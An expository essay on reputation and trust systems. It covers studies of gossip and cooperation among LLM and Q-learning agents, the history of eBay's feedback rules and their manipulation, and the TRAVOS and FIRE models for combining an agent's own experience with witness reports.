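*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents learn from both their own encounters and gossip. After each encounter, an agent writes an evaluation of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It also evaluates how others see it. If it is pleased or displeased with a partner, it can gossip to a listener of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, based on the gossiper's standing and on how much earlier gossip the listener found doubtful, and then updates its own evaluation. Conte and Paolucci would call these evaluations of others "images", since each agent holds its own.

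Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a choice about joining an energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent could break an agreement to share the proceeds. Agents could also decide whom to keep as future partners. Ren and colleagues ran each game five times, then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The figures are rates of cooperation in the last five rounds:

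| Agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Evaluations without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without evaluations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Agents that evaluated partners only from their own encounters did almost as well as those that also gossiped, so most of the benefit came from a trust system, in the sense used for suppliers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap of 0.03 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.04 in each condition, so the experiment doesn't show that gossip helped there.

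Gossip without stored evaluations did better on average than having neither gossip nor stored evaluations, although results varied widely between runs. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without the reputation mechanism, but their figures show this only when they removed gossip as well.

The design also limited how useful gossip could be. An agent could use gossip to drop a partner, but not to form a tie with an agent it had never met, which is when A most needs C's report about D. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was praise, so agents rarely used it to warn one another. With only 20 agents, each could also learn about many of the others by meeting them.

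Another difficulty with the design is that, in the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues described ten of the agents as self-interested and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. The altruists couldn't sustain cooperation alone, since it fell to 9% without evaluations or gossip. But they may have been necessary, because they gave self-interested agents somebody worth impressing from the first round, much like the fixed agents that Anastassacos and colleagues used to steer their learners.

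### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object to RepuNet's altruists for this reason. They also criticize a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which gave agents central access to information about others' dealings and used games with a fixed end, in which cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether agents told only to pursue their own interests would cooperate without this help.

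In their donation game, no pair of agents meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. After each encounter, the recipient sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. On its turn to donate, an agent consults its own memory and the public log of messages. Its memory may help it judge whether a message is truthful, but contains no earlier dealings with the current recipient.

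Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested agents will always defect if the game has a known last round. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so nobody has a reason to earn a good reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the game has no end, gossip can sustain cooperation when agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one. Nowak's conditions use the same ratio as a minimum for the chance of a second meeting or of knowing a reputation, while here it is a minimum for patience. Universal defection remains possible even when agents are patient enough.

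They compared eight models with and without gossip in the endless version, using five random seeds. The figures are the share of rounds in which donors helped:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 |
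| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |

This is much cleaner evidence for gossip than RepuNet provides. Both groups of agents made decisions in the same way and had their own memories, so the difference comes from the public messages. But the experiment can't show how gossip compares with repeated dealings, because it doesn't allow any. Gossip had a very large effect here and almost none in RepuNet, and the simplest explanation is that RepuNet's agents could learn about each other directly.

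The agents also had little time to test one another. Their scores, which rose by 1 for each act of help and fell by 1 for each refusal, ranged from −4 to 4, so each agent made only four decisions as a donor. The models cooperated largely because they could work out in advance that a good reputation would benefit them. Their written reflections support this, since cooperative agents mentioned reputation and long-term gains, while defectors focused on what they would immediately lose by helping.

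Q-learners cannot foresee the value of a good reputation and must learn it through experience. Language models may have already learned it from human writing, which would itself be a favourable start, though one that didn't require adding altruists.

The models in the lower half of the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the incentives most closely. They mostly defected in games with a known end, even with gossip, whereas some of the chat models in the upper half kept helping when it no longer benefited them. Reasoning models were also more likely to criticize defectors, while chat models tended to comment neutrally.

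Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply unless they told agents which digit meant good, and even then several models did worse. A score can support a norm only if agents agree on what it means, and the messages made their meaning clear by stating what the donor did and what the witness thought of it.

They also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two conspirators, because they compared accusations with their own experience. Two differences may explain why Számadó and colleagues found a collapse instead. Deception in their population was a strategy open to everyone, which is a harsher test than two conspirators. Their agents were also simple ones that sorted others into good and bad, and couldn't examine an accusation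 for signs of a lie.

### How far gossip should travel

RepuNet's agents spoke to one listener at a time, and Zhu and colleagues' agents spoke to everybody. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far opinions travelled. Its agents use deep Q-learning rather than language models. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network.

Each agent forms opinions between −1 and 1 of the agents it observes, then averages its opinions with those of all agents within a certain radius. A radius of 0 means no gossip, and an infinite radius means everyone hears everyone. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this averaging rule in 1974 to describe how groups reach agreement.

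In a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in random groups of five for 1,000 rounds. They learned to defect without reputation but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it, whether gossip travelled a short distance, a longer one or to everybody. Wu and Silva don't report the result for a gossip radius of 0 (no gossip) in this game, so the results don't separate the effect of gossip from that of direct observation. They suggest that the radius made little difference because agents saw four others in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the population.

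Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation to its reward, which makes the high rate of cooperation less surprising. Among cooperators, an agent that always defects earns 3 from the game and loses 1 for its reputation, for a total of 2. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 and gains 1, for a total of 3. This bonus rewards a good reputation directly, so agents don't have to learn that a good reputation brings help from others. Zhu and colleagues' agents had no such bonus.

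Wu and Silva's second game, Harvest, does include agents without gossip. Ten agents collect apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain, and they can temporarily remove one another from play. Agents lose standing if they take one of the last apples in view or remove an agent in good standing. Removing an agent with a bad reputation does not lower their own standing, so Harvest has a version of justified punishment.

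Without reputation, agents stripped the field and collected about 50 apples each. With reputation, they collected more than 110 each, even without gossip. Wider gossip raised the harvest further and made agents more likely to leave apples to regrow. As in RepuNet, gossip improved a result that agents had mostly reached without it.

However, even without gossip, the whole population's opinions affected each agent. An agent saw only its own opinions of others, but its bonus depended on the whole population's average opinion of it. Taking the last apple therefore reduced an agent's bonus in proportion to how many others saw it, even though the witnesses never shared their opinions. A comparison based on private experience alone would have to remove this central average as well as gossip.

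The harvest was largest but least equally shared when everyone heard every opinion. Wu and Silva think this happened because the whole population targeted an agent with a bad reputation, repeatedly removing it from play and giving it little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gain in harvest without the loss of equality. Wu and Silva assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, but a false accusation that reached everyone could do the same harm to an agent that had taken nothing.

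## eBay's feedback system: reputation among strangers

Buyers on the online marketplace eBay learn about strangers from public ratings, which eBay has kept since 1996, rather than from gossip as in the donation game. A buyer usually pays before the seller ships, relying on the seller's promise to send the item promptly and as described. If the seller breaks this promise, the buyer may lose the whole price, whereas a seller whose buyer never pays still has the item.

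Earlier customers are the witnesses on eBay. Their reports can't change along a chain, because eBay acts as the kind of central party that Bergstra and Burgess describe. But the buyer rarely knows anything about the customers who wrote the reports.

### From ratings to a score

In eBay's original system, the buyer and seller could rate each other positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a line of text. A user's score was the number of different people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones, so ten positive ratings from one customer counted only once. If 100 buyers praised a seller and three complained, the score was 97. eBay showed the score on the seller's listings, but buyers had to scroll through all the comments to find the complaints.

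The score also mixed two promises, to ship goods and to pay for them, because it added the ratings a person earned as a seller to those earned as a buyer. A seller could therefore build a respectable score by buying cheap items and paying for them. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) reports that about 65% of traders in one set of eBay data had both bought and sold. Bergstra and Burgess would keep a separate number for each promise.

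eBay has changed the rules many times:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Any member can rate any other member |
| 1999–2000 | Only the buyer and seller in a sale can rate each other |
| 2003 | eBay displays the percentage of positive ratings |
| 2004 | A buyer and seller can agree to withdraw their ratings |
| 2007 | Buyers can add detailed ratings that the seller can't answer in kind |
| 2008 | Sellers can no longer rate buyers negatively |
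| 2024–2026 | eBay adds positive ratings itself when buyers leave none |

### Most pairs trade only once

A buyer could do without the feedback score if they had their own record of the seller, but for that they would need to have traded with the seller before. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) followed 1,000 sellers from February to June 1999. These sellers sold 168,680 items to 121,564 different buyers, and 89% of the buyer-seller pairs traded only once in that period.

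About 18% of sales were between people who had already traded with each other in that period, but even this overstates how much buyers could learn about sellers. Most repeat purchases came within a few days of each other, often because the buyer could save on postage by having several items shipped together, so the buyer would have ordered the second item before seeing the first. A longer study would have found more repeat customers, but only a very large number would change the conclusion that a typical buyer had no experience of the seller.

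A seller also had little to fear from a buyer they cheated, who was unlikely to return anyway, so the deterrent had to come from other buyers.

### What the ratings predicted

Resnick and Zeckhauser then looked at 36,233 items that sellers had listed in February 1999 and sold. Buyers rated the seller in about 52% of these sales, and 99.1% of their ratings were positive. Neutral and negative ratings usually meant that something had gone wrong, so Resnick and Zeckhauser counted both as problems. They estimated the probability p that a sale would lead to a reported problem from the seller's earlier ratings:

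ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.94 + 0.77 × ln(problems + 1) − 0.51 × ln(positives + 1)

For a newcomer with no ratings, both logarithms are 0 and p is 1.9%. For a seller with 100 positive ratings and no problems, p is 0.18%. Three negative ratings almost triple that risk, to 0.53%, but lower eBay's score only from 100 to 97, so the score does not reflect most of the useful information in the ratings.

A beta estimate with a flat starting curve would also do badly here, because it would give a newcomer a 50% chance of failure in a market where fewer than 1% of sales led to a reported problem. A buyer on eBay would do better to start from the average failure rate for the whole market and adjust it.

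Resnick and Zeckhauser found that using their formula to reject the riskier half of the items would have avoided more than four-fifths of the reported problems. However, the formula predicts complaints, and many disappointed buyers don't complain. Resnick and Zeckhauser suggest that buyers may be more reluctant to criticize a seller with a long, spotless record. If so, these sellers are less reliable than their feedback makes them look.

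### What a good name was worth

Sellers with better scores often get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or stock better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) separated the effect of reputation from these other factors with a field experiment. John Swanson, a co-author and established dealer in vintage postcards with a score above 2,000, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names created for the experiment. Buyers got the same service either way.

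He sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to roughly 19%, though the established name's advantage is statistically significant in a one-sided test.

The experiment also didn't fully separate public reputation from direct experience. Some bidders had bought from Swanson before and could recognize his usual name. People who had rated him made up 24% of the bidders on lots listed under his established name, but only 11% on lots listed under the new names (counting each person once per lot). Resnick and colleagues concede that his private reputation with these customers could explain some or all of the premium.

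In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and compared 35 more pairs of lots. The names with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and what buyers would pay did not measurably differ. With so few lots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. They think most buyers looked at the score and never clicked through to the complaints. In support, they cite a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

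### Strangers, feedback and partners

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) compared reported history with repeated dealings more directly. In its laboratory game, a buyer and a seller each start a round with 35 cents. The buyer can keep the money or send it to the seller, who then decides whether to ship an imaginary item. If the seller ships, both end with 50 cents. If not, the seller ends with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing. A buyer who cares only about money should buy only if the chance of shipping is above 70%, since 0.7 × 50 = 35.

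The players were 144 students, who each played 30 rounds and switched between buying and selling. Bolton and colleagues divided them equally among three markets:

- **Strangers.** No buyer met the same seller twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past.
- **Feedback.** The matching was the same, but a computer showed the buyer every shipping decision the seller had made.
- **Partners.** The same two people traded in every round, and the buyer saw the same kind of record.

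Standard game theory predicts that feedback works as well as repeated trade between the same two partners. A seller who expects to lose business by cheating has the same reason to ship whether that business comes from one buyer or many. Nowak's conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity have the same form for a similar reason.

The results were very different. Bolton and colleagues measure trust by how often buyers buy, which makes it an action like Jøsang's decision trust rather than an expectation:

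| Market | Buyers who bought | Buyers who bought from a seller with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 37% | 65% |
| Feedback | 56% | 77% |
| Partners | 83% | 93% |

Traders completed trades 2.8 times as often with feedback as among strangers without it, and 1.8 times as often among partners as with feedback. False or missing reports can't explain the gap between feedback and partners, because the computer recorded every decision accurately and automatically.

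Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the cost of testing a newcomer. In the feedback market, buying from a seller with no record returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents a buyer could keep by refusing. A buyer got either 50 cents or nothing, so the average implies that only about 62% of these sellers shipped. The buyer paid for the test, but the seller's future customers got the information. Among partners, the same test returned 40 cents, and the buyer could use the result in every later round.

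Buyers in the feedback market also held one seller's conduct against another. When a seller had shipped its last order, buyers whose own last purchase had arrived bought from it about 67% of the time, while buyers whom another seller had just cheated did so about 58% of the time. An honest seller therefore lost business because other sellers cheated, and part of the benefit of its honesty went to the sellers its customers met next. Among partners, a seller who had shipped last time got the next order about 97% of the time.

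Feedback still changed behaviour a great deal. Buyers in that market were about twice as likely to buy from sellers who had shipped their previous order as from those who hadn't. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds of both the feedback and partners markets, when a good record would soon be of no further use. Most sellers had evidently been shipping to protect their records.

The experiment is strong evidence that repeated dealings can support more trade than even a perfect reputation system, but weaker evidence that people find their own experience more convincing than a report. Partners swapped roles, so a cheated buyer could soon become the seller and refuse to ship in revenge, and that alone may have kept sellers honest. The experiment also assigned buyers to sellers. On eBay, buyers can skip a newcomer they distrust and choose someone else, which gives sellers another reason to protect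 their records and could make feedback more effective than in the laboratory.

### Silence and retaliation

eBay's feedback system depends on buyers who gain little by leaving ratings, which take time to write and mainly help other buyers. A selfish buyer would read others' ratings and write none. Resnick and Zeckhauser were surprised that about half of buyers left ratings anyway. They suggest that people leave a positive rating as a courtesy, like saying thank you, and that many leave no rating after a bad experience.

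Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay transactions. If that is roughly right, eBay's 1999 ratings, 99% of which were positive, greatly overstated how satisfied buyers were.

Resnick and Zeckhauser worked out how a dishonest seller could exploit this silence. If honest sellers disappoint 10% of their customers, but only 0.3% of sales lead to a negative rating, then a disappointed buyer is only about 3% as likely to leave a negative rating as a satisfied buyer is to leave a positive one. A seller who cheated half of its customers would collect about 30 positive ratings before its first negative. They suspected that buyers become much quicker to criticize a seller who already has a complaint, which would stop such a seller sooner, but they had not yet tested this.

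Buyers also had a reason to fear complaining. Until 2008, sellers could answer a negative rating with one of their own, which would hurt buyers who also sold things. *Engineering Trust* examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left neutral, negative or later withdrawn ratings, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive. This pattern suggests retaliation, because a shared problem such as a lost parcel wouldn't explain why sellers waited for the buyer to rate first and then answered so quickly.

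Buyers and sellers could agree to withdraw their ratings, which made retaliation more useful. A seller who answered a negative rating with another gave the buyer a reason to agree to delete both. *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* later reported a laboratory experiment in which traders cooperated more when one side could withdraw a rating without the other's consent.

eBay asked Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels for advice on fixing the problem. They considered two repairs. One was to keep both ratings hidden until each side had rated or the deadline had passed. The other was to keep the open ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating that the seller couldn't see in time to retaliate. They tested both on 192 students in a simulated auction market, where the seller chose the quality of the goods after the auction. Payment was automatic, so a seller never had an honest reason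 to rate a buyer negatively.

With open ratings, the market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Hidden ratings made it 16% more efficient, though that could have been chance, and detailed ratings made it 27% more efficient. Hiding ratings also reduced the share of buyers who left one from about 80% to 68%, while 77% left one when they could add a detailed rating. People apparently rate partly to get a rating back, so a rule that prevents retaliation can also remove a reason to leave one.

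eBay introduced detailed seller ratings in 2007 and took away sellers' power to retaliate the following year. The economist Maryam Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after retaliation ended. This is better evidence than the laboratory result that fear of revenge had been protecting bad sellers, because it comes from real trade.

### New names and invented customers

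A seller with a bad record could also abandon it by registering again with a new email address. eBay made this harder in October 1999, when it began requiring sellers to provide a credit card number or other proof of identity, but Resnick and Zeckhauser noted that this was still possible.

Following Friedman and Resnick, Resnick and Zeckhauser argue that newcomers must pay "initiation dues", such as lower prices, or cheats would lose nothing by starting over. For Swanson's new names, these dues were roughly 8.1% of the price, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot. A seller who kept a $15 payment and started again would therefore need more than 12 sales at the lower price to cancel out the gain. This could deter a dealer who planned to stay in business, but is unlikely to deter someone who meant to cheat a few people and leave. The few positive ratings that Swanson's new names earned didn't measurably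 reduce the dues.

Sellers can also invent customers. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels list the kinds of fraud that eBay recognized, including using second accounts or friends to praise oneself or attack a rival, trading in ratings, and threatening someone with a negative rating to get a concession. eBay limited ratings to completed sales and counted each person once, which made a large score harder to fake because every extra point required another account and another purchase.

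A completed sale doesn't prove that the customer was real. Resnick and colleagues created the negative ratings in their own experiment by using fake buyers to buy postcards from themselves. eBay's score counted each fake buyer's rating as much as a genuine customer's, whereas TRAVOS would discount a witness whose reports had proved inaccurate. Fake customers are also a problem for registries that publish ratings of AI agents.

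### Ratings without raters

It is still hard to know how well marketplace ratings predict a seller's conduct. Hui, Klein and Stahl write in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2024) that it is unclear how many transactions are needed before ratings reveal what kind of seller someone is. Even a company's complete records don't show what buyers experienced, and unhappy buyers are less willing to leave a rating.

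A buyer's silence can therefore be informative. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed "effective percentage positive", or EPP, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including those that nobody rated. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Nosko and Tadelis changed eBay's search results so that some buyers saw more sellers with a high EPP. Those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers in a control group. EPP therefore seems to identify sellers who leave customers satisfied, including customers who would never have complained.

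eBay has since begun to fill these silences with praise. In July 2024, ChannelX (2024), a trade news site, reported that sellers had been surprised to find positive comments from "eBay Automated Feedback" on their profiles. The scheme began with new British sellers who had ten or fewer ratings, according to Value Added Resource's *eBay Introduces Automatic Positive Feedback For Sellers*. eBay extended it to other British sellers in April 2025. Under the rules in eBay's *Introducing automated positive feedback* (2025), a seller gets a positive rating seven days after delivery if tracking shows that the item arrived on time and the buyer hasn't left a rating, reported a problem or opened a return. These ratings count towards both the score and the percentage. Australian sellers began to receive them in March 2026, and eBay's *Get recognised for great service* promises to replace an automatic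 rating if the buyer later leaves one.

eBay now checks some promises itself instead of relying only on customers' reports. It can use tracking records to check whether a parcel came on time, which provides good evidence of delivery and reduces the harm from free riding. But tracking can't show whether the item matched its description. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's sample from 1999, 41 of the 173 neutral and negative comments were about goods that were damaged, misdescribed or not original.

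The automatic ratings also hide the information that Nosko and Tadelis found useful. Suppose sellers X and Y each complete 100 tracked sales on time and get one negative rating. X's customers leave 70 positive ratings and Y's leave 40, so X's EPP is 70% and Y's is 40%. If none of the silent customers reports a problem, eBay adds 29 positive ratings for X and 59 for Y. Both then show 99 positive ratings and one negative. A careful buyer could still tell them apart by counting eBay's comments, but most buyers in Swanson's market apparently didn't even click to look for complaints.

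Another recent change makes criticism more visible. eBay used to delete negative and neutral ratings automatically after certain returns, for example when a seller offered free returns and refunded the buyer. It stopped because of changes in global regulations, according to a notice quoted in Value Added Resource's *Other Shoe Drops On eBay Automatic Positive Feedback*. The change took effect in Australia on 1 May 2026, but eBay is not restoring ratings it had already deleted.

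## FIRE and TRAVOS: own experience combined with reports

Unlike most eBay buyers, a buyer agent that orders parts from the same supplier every week can build its own record of that supplier. This record is more relevant than other agents' reports but takes longer to collect, so designers often combine the two.

In 2006, researchers at the University of Southampton published two models that combine an agent's own experience with reports from others. In TRAVOS, an agent consults witnesses only when it has too little experience of its own. FIRE combines up to four kinds of evidence and weights each by how reliable it seems.

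### When TRAVOS asks for help

Suppose supplier B has kept four promises to buyer A and broken one. TRAVOS starts with the same beta estimate that Mui and colleagues use, which is 5/7, or 0.71. After only five deals, B's true rate could easily be quite different, so TRAVOS also calculates A's confidence, the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.2, the confidence is the area under the beta curve between 0.51 and 0.91, about 0.79.

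The designer sets a minimum confidence. If it is 0.95, A doesn't know enough about B and asks witness C, who reports 16 kept promises and 4 broken ones. If A fully believes C, it adds these deals to its own:

(4 + 16 + 1) / (5 + 20 + 2) = 21/27 = 0.78

A's confidence rises to 0.99, so A can stop asking for reports. C's report outweighs A's own record because it covers four times as many deals. Bergstra and Burgess's agents had to guess such weights because they exchanged only probabilities, but TRAVOS witnesses report counts.

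If B continues to keep about 80% of its promises, A soon stops needing witnesses. Eight kept promises out of ten give a confidence of 0.92, and twelve out of fifteen give 0.96. For the same margin and confidence, the bound that Mui and colleagues use would require 47 deals.

### Checking a witness against later deals

A shouldn't fully believe C without a reason, so TRAVOS compares each witness's past reports with what A later experienced. Another way to find bad witnesses is to discard reports that differ greatly from the majority, but this fails if most witnesses lie. Teacy and colleagues point out that this could easily happen with a supplier nobody has dealt with, since only agents with an incentive to lie would be willing to report on it.

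C's report of 16 and 4 implies an estimate of 17/22, or 0.77. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, and this estimate falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. TRAVOS then looks up A's earlier deals with any supplier for which C had given a report in that band. Suppose there were ten such deals and seven went well. TRAVOS calculates a beta curve for seven successes and three failures, and 54% of the area under it lies between 0.6 and 0.8. C's accuracy for reports in this band is therefore 0.54.

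TRAVOS uses that figure to move C's report towards a flat curve, which represents knowing nothing. A flat curve has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, while C's has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.09. The adjusted values are:

mean: 0.5 + 0.54 × (0.77 − 0.5) = 0.65

standard deviation: 0.29 + 0.54 × (0.09 − 0.29) = 0.18

A beta curve with these values corresponds to about 2.9 kept promises and 1.1 broken ones, so C's twenty deals now count as four. A's estimate of B becomes 0.72 instead of 0.78. A's confidence reaches only 0.89, so A has to ask another witness.

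This is a harsh discount for a witness whose reports have matched events well, but ten deals can't show much about a witness's accuracy. A witness with no history starts with an accuracy of 0.2, the width of one band, and its report of twenty deals would count as about one deal. If only two of the ten earlier deals had gone well, C's accuracy would be below 0.01 and A would effectively ignore it.

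Adjusting the standard deviation also limits what a liar can gain by inventing a long history. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a curve with a mean of 0.66, based on about 800 deals. Without the adjustment, an unfavourable report of about 400 deals lowers the mean to 0.61, and one of about 10,000 deals lowers it to 0.51. In the example with B, C could claim 1,600 kept promises and 400 broken ones. With an accuracy of 0.54, those 2,000 deals would count as about nine, so making the claim a hundred times larger would only about double its influence.

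TRAVOS doesn't try to work out why a report was wrong, which A usually can't tell anyway. C may have lied, or the suppliers may have treated C better than A, and in both cases C's reports are a poor guide for A. However, TRAVOS wastes good information when a witness always reverses the truth, because it only shrinks the witness's reports when A could reverse them. The bands also cause a problem when suppliers keep exactly 80% of their promises. Half the curve then always falls outside the band, so even a perfectly honest witness would never get an accuracy much above 0.5.

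### How TRAVOS coped with liars

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market of 101 suppliers whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A buyer estimated each rate with the help of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported what they had seen, noisy ones added random errors, and liars reversed their estimates, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A buyer that always guessed 0.5 would have been wrong by about 0.25 on average.

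The first experiments compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System (BRS), which drops reports far from the average, when the buyer had no dealings of its own with sellers. When some or all witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as BRS, and it improved as the buyer gained experience of the witnesses. BRS never improved because it didn't learn from past reports. When all 20 witnesses lied, both did worse than guessing 0.5, although TRAVOS did less badly. BRS was slightly more accurate when every witness was noisy and the buyer had fewer than ten past interactions with each, probably because random errors tend to cancel out in an average.

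A second experiment tested each source alone and both together. Buyers with few dealings of their own did about as well with both sources as with reports alone, and their estimates improved as they dealt more with the suppliers. But when half the witnesses lied, adding reports temporarily made estimates worse than those based only on the buyers' own dealings. The buyers had only 10 past interactions with each witness, too few to identify the liars. The problem disappeared with 20 interactions.

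These tests assume that suppliers' behaviour never changes. TRAVOS gives a promise that B broke last year the same weight as one it broke yesterday, and Teacy and colleagues left the problem of changing behaviour for later work.

### The four parts of FIRE

FIRE, whose name combines *fides*, the Latin for trust, with "reputation", gives old evidence less weight. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it for systems where agents constantly arrive, leave and change their conduct. An agent rates each deal from −1 to 1, separately for matters such as quality and honesty. FIRE then combines ratings from four sources, with these default weights:

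| Part | What A uses to judge D | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | Its own ratings of D | 1 |
| Role-based trust | Rules about agents in D's position | 1 |
| Witness reputation | Ratings it collects from other buyers | 0.5 |
| Certified reputation | Customers' ratings that D presents | 0.25 |

Interaction trust is an average of A's own ratings, with more weight on recent deals. In Huynh's experiments, a rating lost half its weight every five rounds. Role-based trust depends on rules that A's owner writes, for example that ordinary sellers usually deliver slightly lower quality than agreed. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir call this prejudice.

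For witness reputation, A has to find agents that have dealt with D. It asks two acquaintances, and each either sends its ratings of D or names two other agents to ask. Huynh limited these chains of referrals to five links, but one question could still reach 62 agents.

Certified reputation avoids this search. After each deal, D asks its customer for a digitally signed rating, which D cannot alter. D keeps the ratings it likes and shows them to new customers, as a job applicant provides references. These ratings probably make D look better than it is, since D leaves out the bad ones and a customer may hesitate to sign a bad rating if D could retaliate.

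References are most useful to a buyer that has just joined the system. The buyer has no record of D and may not know anyone to ask, but D has a strong incentive to collect references and needs only a few satisfied customers to do so. References don't help a new supplier that has no customers yet. Huynh suggests that this kind of supplier join a scheme that vouches for its members, such as a manufacturer's list of authorised dealers, which buyers can recognise through role-based rules.

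### Combining the parts

FIRE gives each part's result a reliability between 0 and 1, which increases with the number of recent ratings and decreases if the ratings disagree. Suppose A rates a kept promise 1 and a broken one −1, and all the ratings of B are new. A's own record of four kept promises and one broken one has an average of 0.6. With Huynh's settings, five new ratings give a reliability of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, and FIRE multiplies this by 0.68 because the ratings disagree, which leaves 0.66. Suppose also that witnesses report two kept promises and two broken ones, and that B presents three perfect references:

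| Evidence | Average | Reliability | Reliability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own deals | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Witness reports | 0 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| B's references | 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

A has no role-based rule for B, so its overall value is:

(0.66 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0 + 0.22 × 1) / (0.66 + 0.23 + 0.22) = 0.55

FIRE gives the references the highest reliability because they all agree, but they agree because B selected them. FIRE treats disagreement among ratings as a sign of unreliability, which penalizes an honest, mixed record. The low weight for references partly corrects this, but it has no effect on the overall value when A has no other ratings to use. If a stranger, D, presents three perfect references, D's overall value is 1, which is higher than B's. FIRE gives that value an overall reliability of only 0.08, but the buyers in Huynh's experiments compared suppliers by value alone.

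Fixed weights would also be wrong if witnesses became less honest over time. Huynh therefore proposes that A compare each part's prediction with the outcome and adjust the weights accordingly.

### What each part contributed

Huynh tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 suppliers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each method of choosing a supplier had its own group of 500 buyers. A deal could bring a buyer anything from −10 to 10, and service got worse if the buyer was too far from the supplier. Witnesses and referees were honest at first.

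Buyers that chose at random averaged about −1 per deal. FIRE buyers soon averaged around 6, and their gain over random choice was about 40% larger than that of buyers using SPORAS, an older system. SPORAS pools everyone's ratings centrally, so after ten rounds it used about 16 ratings to judge a supplier, while FIRE used about three. Huynh attributes FIRE's advantage to the extra weight it gives to a buyer's own deals. A distant buyer receives a different service from the same supplier, but SPORAS treats all ratings alike.

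To find out what each part contributed, Huynh compared buyers with and without it. Adding witness reports to own dealings raised buyers' gains substantially and sooner, and so did adding references. He then added references for buyers that already used the other two. Average gains per deal were:

| Evidence | 1st deal | 5th deal | 10th deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dealings and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
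| Own dealings, witnesses and references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

Buyers that used only their own experience needed more than 100 deals to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than buyers with references did after five. The simulation also ran about 15 times faster with references than with the search for witnesses. The buyers' results are the clearest evidence in Huynh's work for combining sources, because the buyers differed only in the information they used. He didn't test role-based trust this way because its rules depend on the application.

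FIRE also performed well when the market changed. Buyers' gains stayed around 6 when suppliers moved, left or gradually changed their quality. Gains fell to about 4 when suppliers could suddenly switch from one type to another, such as from good to bad. When every kind of change happened at once, FIRE buyers still gained between 4 and 5, while SPORAS buyers did little better than those choosing at random.

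### Lies and friendly references

Huynh then allowed witnesses and referees to lie, and added a way to rate their credibility. After a deal, A compares its own rating with each witness's report. If C reported 0.8 and A's rating is 0.5, the difference is 0.3, so C gets a credibility rating of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the difference is 0.5 or more, C gets −1. FIRE ignores witnesses whose average credibility is 0 or less. It rates an agent's credibility as a witness separately from its credibility as a referee.

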